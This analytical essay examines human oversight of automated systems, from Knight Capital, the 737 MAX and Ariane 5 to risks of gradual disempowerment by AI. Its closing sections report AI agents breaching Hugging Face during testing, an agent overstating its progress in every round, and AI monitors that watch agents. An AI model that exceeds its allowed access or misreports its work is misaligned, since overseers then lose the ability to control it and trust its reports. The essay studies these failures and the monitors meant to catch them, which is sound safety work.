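In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. On the morning of 1 August, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

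Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it began installing new code, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician left the new code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on that server, and without the counter Power Peg kept sending orders.

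The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., when Knight's system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had understood them could have taken the server out of use before the market opened at 9:30.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, or about $10.2 million per minute of faulty trading. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This estimate is rough because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed those positions.

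Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, and the delay after that came mainly from trying to understand it. The account also held shares from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders began to trigger it there as well.

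Undoing a recent update is sensible when a system misbehaves, and it would have done little harm if Knight had first disconnected the router from the market. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, they could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly and all passed through that account, they would have exceeded the limit in about one second.

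### A five-second pause

An automatic stop seems to have worked during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The investigators traced the fall to E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them with one another. This raised the volume, so the program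 sold faster, although few investors wanted to hold the contracts. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

By 2:45:28 the price had dropped more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

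The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it probably helped by interrupting the rapid selling and giving buyers time to make new offers. Nobody had to know the cause of the crash for the pause to help, and people went on debating that cause for years. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

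We can't tell from one recovery whether the pause caused it, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee advising the two regulators thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news was moving the market.

The pause covered only the futures. In individual shares and funds, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their values moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. This happened partly because many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check what was going on, which left few buyers. Each firm was being careful, but together they made the market worse for anyone still trading. A pause across the whole market avoids this problem by stopping everyone at once. The exchanges later cancelled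 the most extreme trades, but most physical accidents can't be reversed in this way.

### Circuit breakers buy time

The US introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987. According to the SEC, regulators began testing pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and approved a system of price bands in May 2012. The official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current rules.

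| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | The whole market | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20 percent at any time of day | The whole market | The rest of the day |
| A share's price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds | That share | 5 minutes |

A circuit breaker gives people more time to step in by pausing trading. At the speed of the Flash Crash, a market's loss would grow from 7 to 13 percent in about five and a half minutes. A 15-minute halt during that fall would give people about 20 minutes in total to find out what was happening.

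But a circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures. Knight's trades moved some companies' share prices by more than 10 percent and others by much less, so rules based on price could miss much of such a fault. Comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it would have exposed the problem almost at once.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors fear being stuck with shares they can't sell, so they sell sooner as prices near the threshold. This makes the halt more likely, which traders call the "magnet effect". China's experience seems to fit the model. It introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 percent threshold in January 2016, but abolished it soon after it was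 triggered on two of its first four days (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

Chen and colleagues also found that prices of S&P 500 futures became more volatile as the market approached a halt. Their model suggests that a circuit breaker can itself cause this, but large falls tend to make investors nervous even without one, so the futures data are weaker evidence for that effect. The findings are a better argument against halting trading after small falls than against halts in general. They also matter for other emergency stops, because operators who expect a stop to cause trouble may work around it.

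### The 737 MAX: a function the pilots had not been told about

Pilots can't pause an aircraft in the air, so they need controls that work while the danger continues. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor set off an automatic function called MCAS. The accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS corrected for this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS relied on a reading from one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse an MCAS movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed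 a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered almost every movement, but did not fully counter the last few. Two switches would have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. A different crew had used them when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and landed safely.

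Flight 610's crew thus had a working control and several minutes to use it, but they did not know about MCAS. Boeing had removed references to the function from the material it gave pilots, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

A procedure helps only if people recognise when to use it. Boeing thought pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included using the cut-out switches and worked whatever the cause. But Boeing expected pilots to identify a continuous movement of the stabiliser, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped and started again.

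Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a failed sensor. The NTSB notes that the test therefore omitted the other effects of such a failure. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to consider several possible emergencies instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

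AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing also followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that pilots would respond to changes within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator session years before the crashes, and he judged the result catastrophic.

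Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators thought the more rigorous analysis required for the higher categories could have revealed the design's problems. The designers had in effect counted human oversight as a safeguard and built fewer safeguards of other kinds. When designers expect too much of a human supervisor, the whole system is less safe than their analysis suggests.

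### Knowing about the switch was not enough

The danger was already known by the time of the second accident. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had described the effects of a faulty sensor in an emergency directive and told pilots to set the cut-out switches to cut-out and leave them in that position. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them soon after MCAS began pushing the nose down.

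But the stabiliser was already in a nose-down position. The cut-out switches stopped MCAS by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric control. The crew could still move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but this becomes very hard at high speed, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric movements of the stabiliser in the nose-up direction, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

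The Ethiopian crew had a way to stop the faulty function, but using it removed the easiest way to undo what the function had already done. A stop control can work exactly as designed and still be inadequate in this way, because people also need to be able to recover after using it. That depends on how late they use it.

Other factors contributed to both accidents. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine, and the NTSB later argued that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft, including its speed. Boeing's assumptions still don't hold, because the three crews that encountered the fault each responded differently, and none responded as the safety assessment had predicted.

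Sometimes a control behaves in a way its users don't expect. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus was approaching Nagoya in Japan when a pilot accidentally set the automatic system to abandon the landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue, believing this would override the autopilot. In that mode it didn't, and the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

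### When a stop costs too much

The pilots of Flight 302 had only minutes to act, but regulators could have grounded the fleet at any time in the 132 days between the two crashes. According to the House Committee's report, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, apparently because it thought the emergency directive would control the risk until then. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

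It is hard to know how much the expected cost influenced the FAA's earlier decision. But in general, people need stronger evidence to justify a more expensive stop. Suppose that an accident would cost H, a precautionary stop would certainly prevent it, and the stop itself would cost C. Leaving aside everything except money, the stop is worthwhile if the probability of an accident, p, satisfies:

p > C / H

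If an accident would cost $100 million and stopping the system would cost $1 million, stopping is justified once the chance of an accident exceeds 1 percent. If the company has dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand, so that a stop would cost $40 million, the chance must exceed 40 percent. Managers who gather evidence until they are that sure may run out of time to intervene.

Dependence on a system makes oversight slower and more expensive. This can happen gradually, without anyone deciding to give up control. Each new use of the system may save money and cause no trouble, but also make the system more expensive to stop.

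### Could a society become unable to switch off its machines?

Some writers think whole societies could end up in this position. The best-known version of this argument reached a wide audience through "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only after reading it that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the reasoning in the passage deserved an answer.

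Kaczynski argued that people could come to depend on machines without deliberately handing them power or the machines seizing it. As society became more complex, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complicated for people to make. People would then be unable to switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide."

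In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that AI would be much better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher company profits, than at achieving what those measures stand for. Institutions run this way might look successful while their real results deteriorated, and people would gradually lose the ability to correct them. Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and their failures cause other systems to fail.

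"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The paper cites states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often give them less say. On this account, people could lose control even if no AI system had goals of its own.

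These arguments share several premises, which could be true or false separately:

- Organisations will keep handing over important decisions, because those that hold back will fall behind.
- People will lose the ability to do the work themselves or judge whether AI is doing it well.
- No substitute will be ready, so switching the systems off would do unacceptable harm.
- What the systems do will move away from what people want, and people will be unable to steer it back.

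The argument depends heavily on its last premise. Cities can't safely switch off their water supply either, but few people conclude that cities have lost control of it.

Strong evidence shows that companies hand over decisions to automated systems when it saves money. There is some evidence that people lose skills, though the study of Polish endoscopists shows how hard the loss is to measure. Support for the other two premises comes mostly from analogies, such as the one to oil states, which may respond poorly to their citizens for reasons unrelated to their need for taxes.

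### Objections from experience

One objection is that people already depend on power grids and financial systems and still control them. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week, and the banks that reopened soon regained their depositors' trust. Electricity is harder to do without, but operators can switch off part of a grid to save the rest. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut off power to millions of people because too many power stations had failed. It later reported that the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a collapse that could have taken weeks or longer to repair.

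The Texas case shows that people can still control a system they depend on, but that using that control can cause harm. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold in homes without power. The operators could act because they had planned for this kind of emergency, understood the system and could shut off parts of it.

Electricity grids and banks are a good test of the premise that no one can interrupt a system they depend on, and that premise looks too strong. But people still make most of the important decisions in running them. Kulveit and his co-authors are worried about a society in which those people have been replaced, and we can't learn much about that from a grid run by human engineers.

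In a public comment on "Gradual Disempowerment", the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that dependence on AI would lead people to lose influence if developers could cheaply make each system follow its operator's intentions. People could then use their own AI systems to look after their interests. This argument seems persuasive for people who own or control such systems, but less so for those who do not. It also assumes that developers can make AI systems follow their operators' intentions, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

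Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University challenged the first premise in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, giving institutions time to adapt, and think companies will usually keep control because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Knight Capital does not fit the second point well. The company had strong financial reasons to control its router and had lost nearly $7.5 million to another automated error less than a year earlier. It responded to that earlier error by fixing the particular problem that caused it. Still, other firms could learn from Knight's losses, and a gradual spread would give them more opportunities to do so.

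Sienicki and Sienicki, who take catastrophic scenarios seriously, also count humanity as permanently disempowered only if people lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way of regaining it. People can delegate a great deal to a system without being permanently disempowered, as long as they can still replace it or revise its powers.

### From a local failure to a catastrophe

Too little time and unusable controls can both turn a fault into a disaster, as happened with the 737 MAX and at Knight. But in both cases people outside the failing system could still limit the damage. Knight eventually stopped its router, and regulators grounded the MAX. A local failure would become a catastrophe for a whole society only if it spread widely, continued despite attempts to stop it and left people unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each of these steps needs its own evidence.

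The blackout of 14 August 2003 showed how failures can spread. A software fault silenced the alarms in the control room of an Ohio power company, and its operators did not realise for over an hour. As power lines failed, the operators took no effective action. Once the last important line was lost, the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes, cutting off power to some 50 million people. The official investigation concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand, less than 3 percent of what the region eventually lost, could have prevented the wider collapse.

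A shared component can make many systems fail at once without a chain reaction. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. If many organisations relied on the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, and they could not use one another as a backup.

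The evidence that people fail at the later steps is much weaker. Most customers had power again within two days of the 2003 blackout, and most of the computers that crashed in the 2024 outage were working within about ten days. In the AI incidents of 2026, the companies and the UK AI Security Institute could stop the agents' test runs once they decided to. These cases are evidence against the idea that complex systems are already beyond human control. We can learn less from them about a future in which people depend on the agents too much to stop them.

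Dependence is the most likely of the three obstacles to turn a widespread failure into a lasting one, because it can keep people both from stopping a system in time and from recovering afterwards. Many power stations, for example, need outside electricity to start, so grid operators keep some generators that can start on their own. Organisations that use AI may need something similar, such as staff and records that remain useful when the models are off. Even the investigators of the 2026 incidents relied on AI to read the agents' transcripts.

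## Can systems be relied on to find and correct their own faults?

When people can't notice, understand or stop a danger in time, they have to rely on the system to correct itself. Many systems do this well. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm for years without anyone watching it. Whether a more complex system deserves the same trust depends on how it detects a fault and what it does in response.

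### How feedback works

Most automatic correction uses feedback. A sensor measures the state of the system, and a controller compares the reading with a target and acts to reduce the difference. If the target is 20°C and the reading is 17°C, a thermostat turns on the heating. It doesn't need to identify whether an open window or a frosty night lowered the temperature, because heating counters both. Feedback can deal with causes that its designers never thought of, as long as those causes affect the measurement and the available action can counter them.

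The correction also has to be the right size. Suppose a controller responds to each error with a correction k times as large as the error. Then:

next error = (1 − k) × current error

Suppose a controller changes a room's temperature by k times the error it measures. If k is 1, a single correction removes the error, and if k is 0.5, each correction halves it. If k is 2.5, a room that is 3 degrees too cold becomes 4.5 degrees too warm, then 6.75 degrees too cold. Each correction makes the error larger, even though the sensor is accurate and the correction goes in the right direction. Delay can have the same effect, because a controller that acts on old readings keeps correcting an error that is already gone.

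A system can also go wrong by acting on a false reading. If a lamp next to the thermostat makes it read 4 degrees too high, the controller will hold the reading at 20°C while the room stays at 16°C, and its records will show no error. On the 737 MAX, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down to correct an angle that existed only in a faulty sensor's readings.

Designers also have to make assumptions about what each action will do. For example, software in a data centre may remove any server that responds slowly, because a slow server is usually broken. But if the servers are slow because there are too few of them, removing one increases the load on the rest.

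### Forster's Mending Apparatus

E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" describes a society that trusts completely in self-repair. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. One part of it, the Mending Apparatus, repairs the rest. When the music develops a strange noise and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to the responsible committee and then get used to the faults. Eventually the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and the public agrees to wait patiently for it to recover, but it never does. By then nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole, and the people who depend on it die when it stops.

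This story describes a specific mistake, though a story is not evidence. The people treat the Mending Apparatus as if it were separate from the Machine, when it is part of the Machine and can fail along with it. Their trust is understandable because the apparatus has worked for generations, but a long record of repairing other things is little evidence that it can repair itself.

### Where automatic correction works

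The automatic shutdown system in nuclear reactors deserves a good deal of trust. At Three Mile Island, it worked within seconds, long before the operators understood what was wrong. In reactors of that type, electric power holds the control rods above the core. If the power fails, or a safety circuit cuts it, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction. The system therefore works even in a power failure, which would disable many other safeguards. It also doesn't need to diagnose the fault, because stopping the chain reaction is almost always the right response, though the core still needs cooling afterwards.

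Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft have a harder task, because they must choose between two actions and the wrong one could cause a crash. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how the standard system, TCAS, makes this choice. Equipment on each aircraft sends radio signals to others nearby, and their replies reveal their position and height. A computer then calculates when the two aircraft will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots when that point is 48 seconds away, so that they can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it instructs them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate these instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

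The designers expected each crew to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. Over the remaining 30 seconds, one aircraft would move 750 feet up and the other 750 feet down, putting about 1,500 feet between them. TCAS keeps measuring in the meantime and can strengthen or reverse an instruction that isn't working. The pilots still have to carry out the instruction, but the system diagnoses the problem and decides what to do, which are the steps that usually take people the longest.

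TCAS can respond only to aircraft that reply to its signals. In 2006 a business jet whose radio equipment had stopped replying collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil. Neither crew received a warning, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

### Überlingen: two sources of instructions

The accident the FAA describes happened near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, while also guiding a late arrival from another screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and somebody had programmed the backup telephones incorrectly. A controller in Germany, whose own alert was working, tried three times to call Zurich but could not get through.

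The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, but was told the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing everyone on board.

Each crew had followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could easily take to mean that the controller had priority. The German investigators saw TCAS as a last line of defence. FlightGlobal quotes them as saying that the system's philosophy allows only one procedure after a TCAS instruction, which is to follow it. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes their conclusion that the aircraft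 would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's.

This is good evidence for automatic correction. TCAS detected the danger without the controller's radar, alerts or telephones, so it still worked on a night when most other safeguards had failed. But the controller's instruction might have worked too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The crews needed to follow the same source of instructions, but nobody had given them a common rule for choosing it.

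TCAS also did not adapt to the Tupolev crew's actions. With both aircraft descending, it told the Boeing to descend faster and later told the Tupolev to climb faster. It never reversed either instruction, although it was designed to be able to. Engineers later revised the reversal logic.

### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

Unlike TCAS, the backup on the first Ariane 5 rocket was not independent. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other ready to take over. According to extracts from the official report published by Universität Bielefeld, the backup failed first, at 36.7 seconds, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

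The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces both failures to software that tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value small enough. They had found seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They thought the other three could not grow too large. The calculation that failed was no longer useful after liftoff.

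When the conversion failed, each unit reported an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but a design error is present in every copy. The result was the loss of what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board suggested that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates instead.

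Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran that test, because the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's flight path. The specification also did not state the limits within which the unit would work. Simulations of complete flights used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Board concluded that the programme had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be faulty, and argued that software should be assumed faulty until shown to be correct.

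### How much does a second monitor help?

The same problem affects automated monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous events, and staff receive an alarm if either detects one. If the monitors fail independently, 1 percent of the events will get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

But the monitors may share a weakness. They may read the same incomplete log, for example, or their designers may have tested them on the same examples. Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. It divides each monitor's failures into a share β that affects every monitor at once and a remainder that occurs independently. If each monitor misses a share p of events, then for n monitors:

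share missed by all = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the failures are shared (β = 0.2), the two monitors together miss 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6 percent of events, more than two and a half times as many as independent monitors would miss.

| Share of failures in common | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 percent | 1.4% | 0.6% |
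| 20 percent | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50 percent | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even when a fifth of the failures are shared, a second monitor is still worthwhile because it reduces misses from 10 percent to 2.6 percent. A third monitor barely helps, and no number of extra monitors can bring misses below 2 percent. Shared failures matter even more when the monitors are good. Two independent monitors that each miss 1 percent of events would together miss one in 10,000. If a fifth of their failures were shared, they would miss about 21 in 10,000.

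Engineers can estimate β for equipment that has failed many times, but an emerging risk has no record of failures to estimate it from. For the design error in Ariane 5, β was effectively 1, although the two units may well have been independent with respect to the hardware faults the engineers had in mind.

### When the repair system breaks

Automation can also cause a fault that it cannot repair, as happened on the night of 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company's software deleted the network addresses of one of its main databases.

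AWS has hundreds of thousands of these address records, and software updates them constantly. One program writes plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, each from a separate location, so that the service can survive the loss of one. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, a second copy applied a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second copy deleted that old plan while it was in use.

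This left the database's record empty and blocked all three copies from applying further plans. Engineers found the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Having three copies protected the service against losing one, but it also let two of them interfere with each other. This is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity.

The effects lasted until the following afternoon. A system that manages AWS's servers fell so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and it kept adding them back to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers tried several measures before slowing the incoming work and restarting some of the machines. Meanwhile, automatic health checks were failing on working equipment because new servers did not yet have their full network settings. The software then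 took that equipment out of service, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removals.

A smaller failure that night shows how narrowly designers may define a fault. AWS's customer support site was supposed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

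This is evidence against leaving automation to repair itself, but not against using it. People could not keep that many records up to date by hand, and no one can tell from one outage how many faults the software had corrected without customers noticing. AWS switched off the two address programs worldwide until it could correct them, and decided to limit how much equipment the health checks could remove at once.

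### Repairs that cause outages

A repair is a change to a working system, so it can introduce a new fault. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press, describes several failures in November 2026. A Microsoft outage on 11 November disrupted email around the world, and the company later found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. On 17 November an internal National Security Agency network for classified information went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance.

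Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the NSA outage to urgent security repairs. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Clayton said some systems did not "come back up" as expected afterwards. This is one official's explanation, and it covers only the NSA outage. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, and neither the government nor the companies found any link between the failures.

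Still, the pressure that Clayton described is likely to continue. A flaw stays open to attack while people carefully test its repair. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's warning that attackers are using AI to work backwards from published repairs to the flaws they fix. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told them that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs, organisations will more often have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing an untested repair.

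### Can language models correct their own answers?

Many AI systems have a language model review its own work, which makes the model its own sensor in a feedback loop. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning questions this way. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model whether its first answer was right, which removes the hardest part of the task.

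Later work suggests that models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models the same errors in two forms, either as part of the user's message or as part of the model's own answer. A model might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3, but leave the error alone when it appeared in its own text. Tsui measured the difference like this:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after the user's error)

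The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent, so a model that reached the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28 percent of the time after its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models already had much of the ability to correct their own errors but did not use it.

However, these errors were planted, and the models had not been trained to reason at length. When Tsui showed models real mistakes of their own, presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. *Cross-Context Review*, a 2026 paper, proposes having a model review its work in a separate session, where the work would appear as outside material. Tsui's figures suggest that this would catch some mistakes but miss most of them.

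Whether self-review works also depends on how easily the model can check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without outside help. The table gives the results for two of the models on two tasks, as percentages of all questions. The first task was a set of logic puzzles in which a model had to satisfy several conditions at once. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. The second was a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

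| Model and task | Right at first | Right after review | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers and scored slightly worse as a result. The stronger model did better but gained little. So the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, though self-review still can't be relied on where answers are hard to check.

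Outside feedback helps more, and the newest models use it very well. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for a small older model to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0 percent. Some of the weaker models responded poorly to the feedback. One typically left the length unchanged when the program asked for anything between 10 words fewer and 20 words more. Failing models often returned to a draft that the program had already rejected.

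Few real tasks have a check as reliable as a program that counts words. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested an AI agent on an open-ended task in which success depended on the reactions of simulated users, which the agent could not observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of work, but 56 percent of the rounds brought none. When a separate AI judge read the agent's work and its changes, 44 percent of the rounds it accepted had made the results worse, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. The results were better when an evaluator with access to the users' reactions judged the work than when the agent judged itself.

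When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task whose success was visible in the work itself, it stopped accepting false progress. Their study was a small pilot with simulated users, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents, but the pattern fits the other results. A more capable judge can't make up for a missing measurement. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, attributes most of the benefit of models repairing their own code to the tests they run, and little to their commentary on what went wrong.

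### AI that watches AI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides evidence about automated monitors outside the laboratory. OpenAI now runs AI monitors that examine its agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running at the time.

OpenAI's claim about the monitor is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail, and a monitor will usually look better on an incident that its designers have already examined. The monitor would also have helped only if the staff had acted on its alert. In June they received a real alert and let the test continue.

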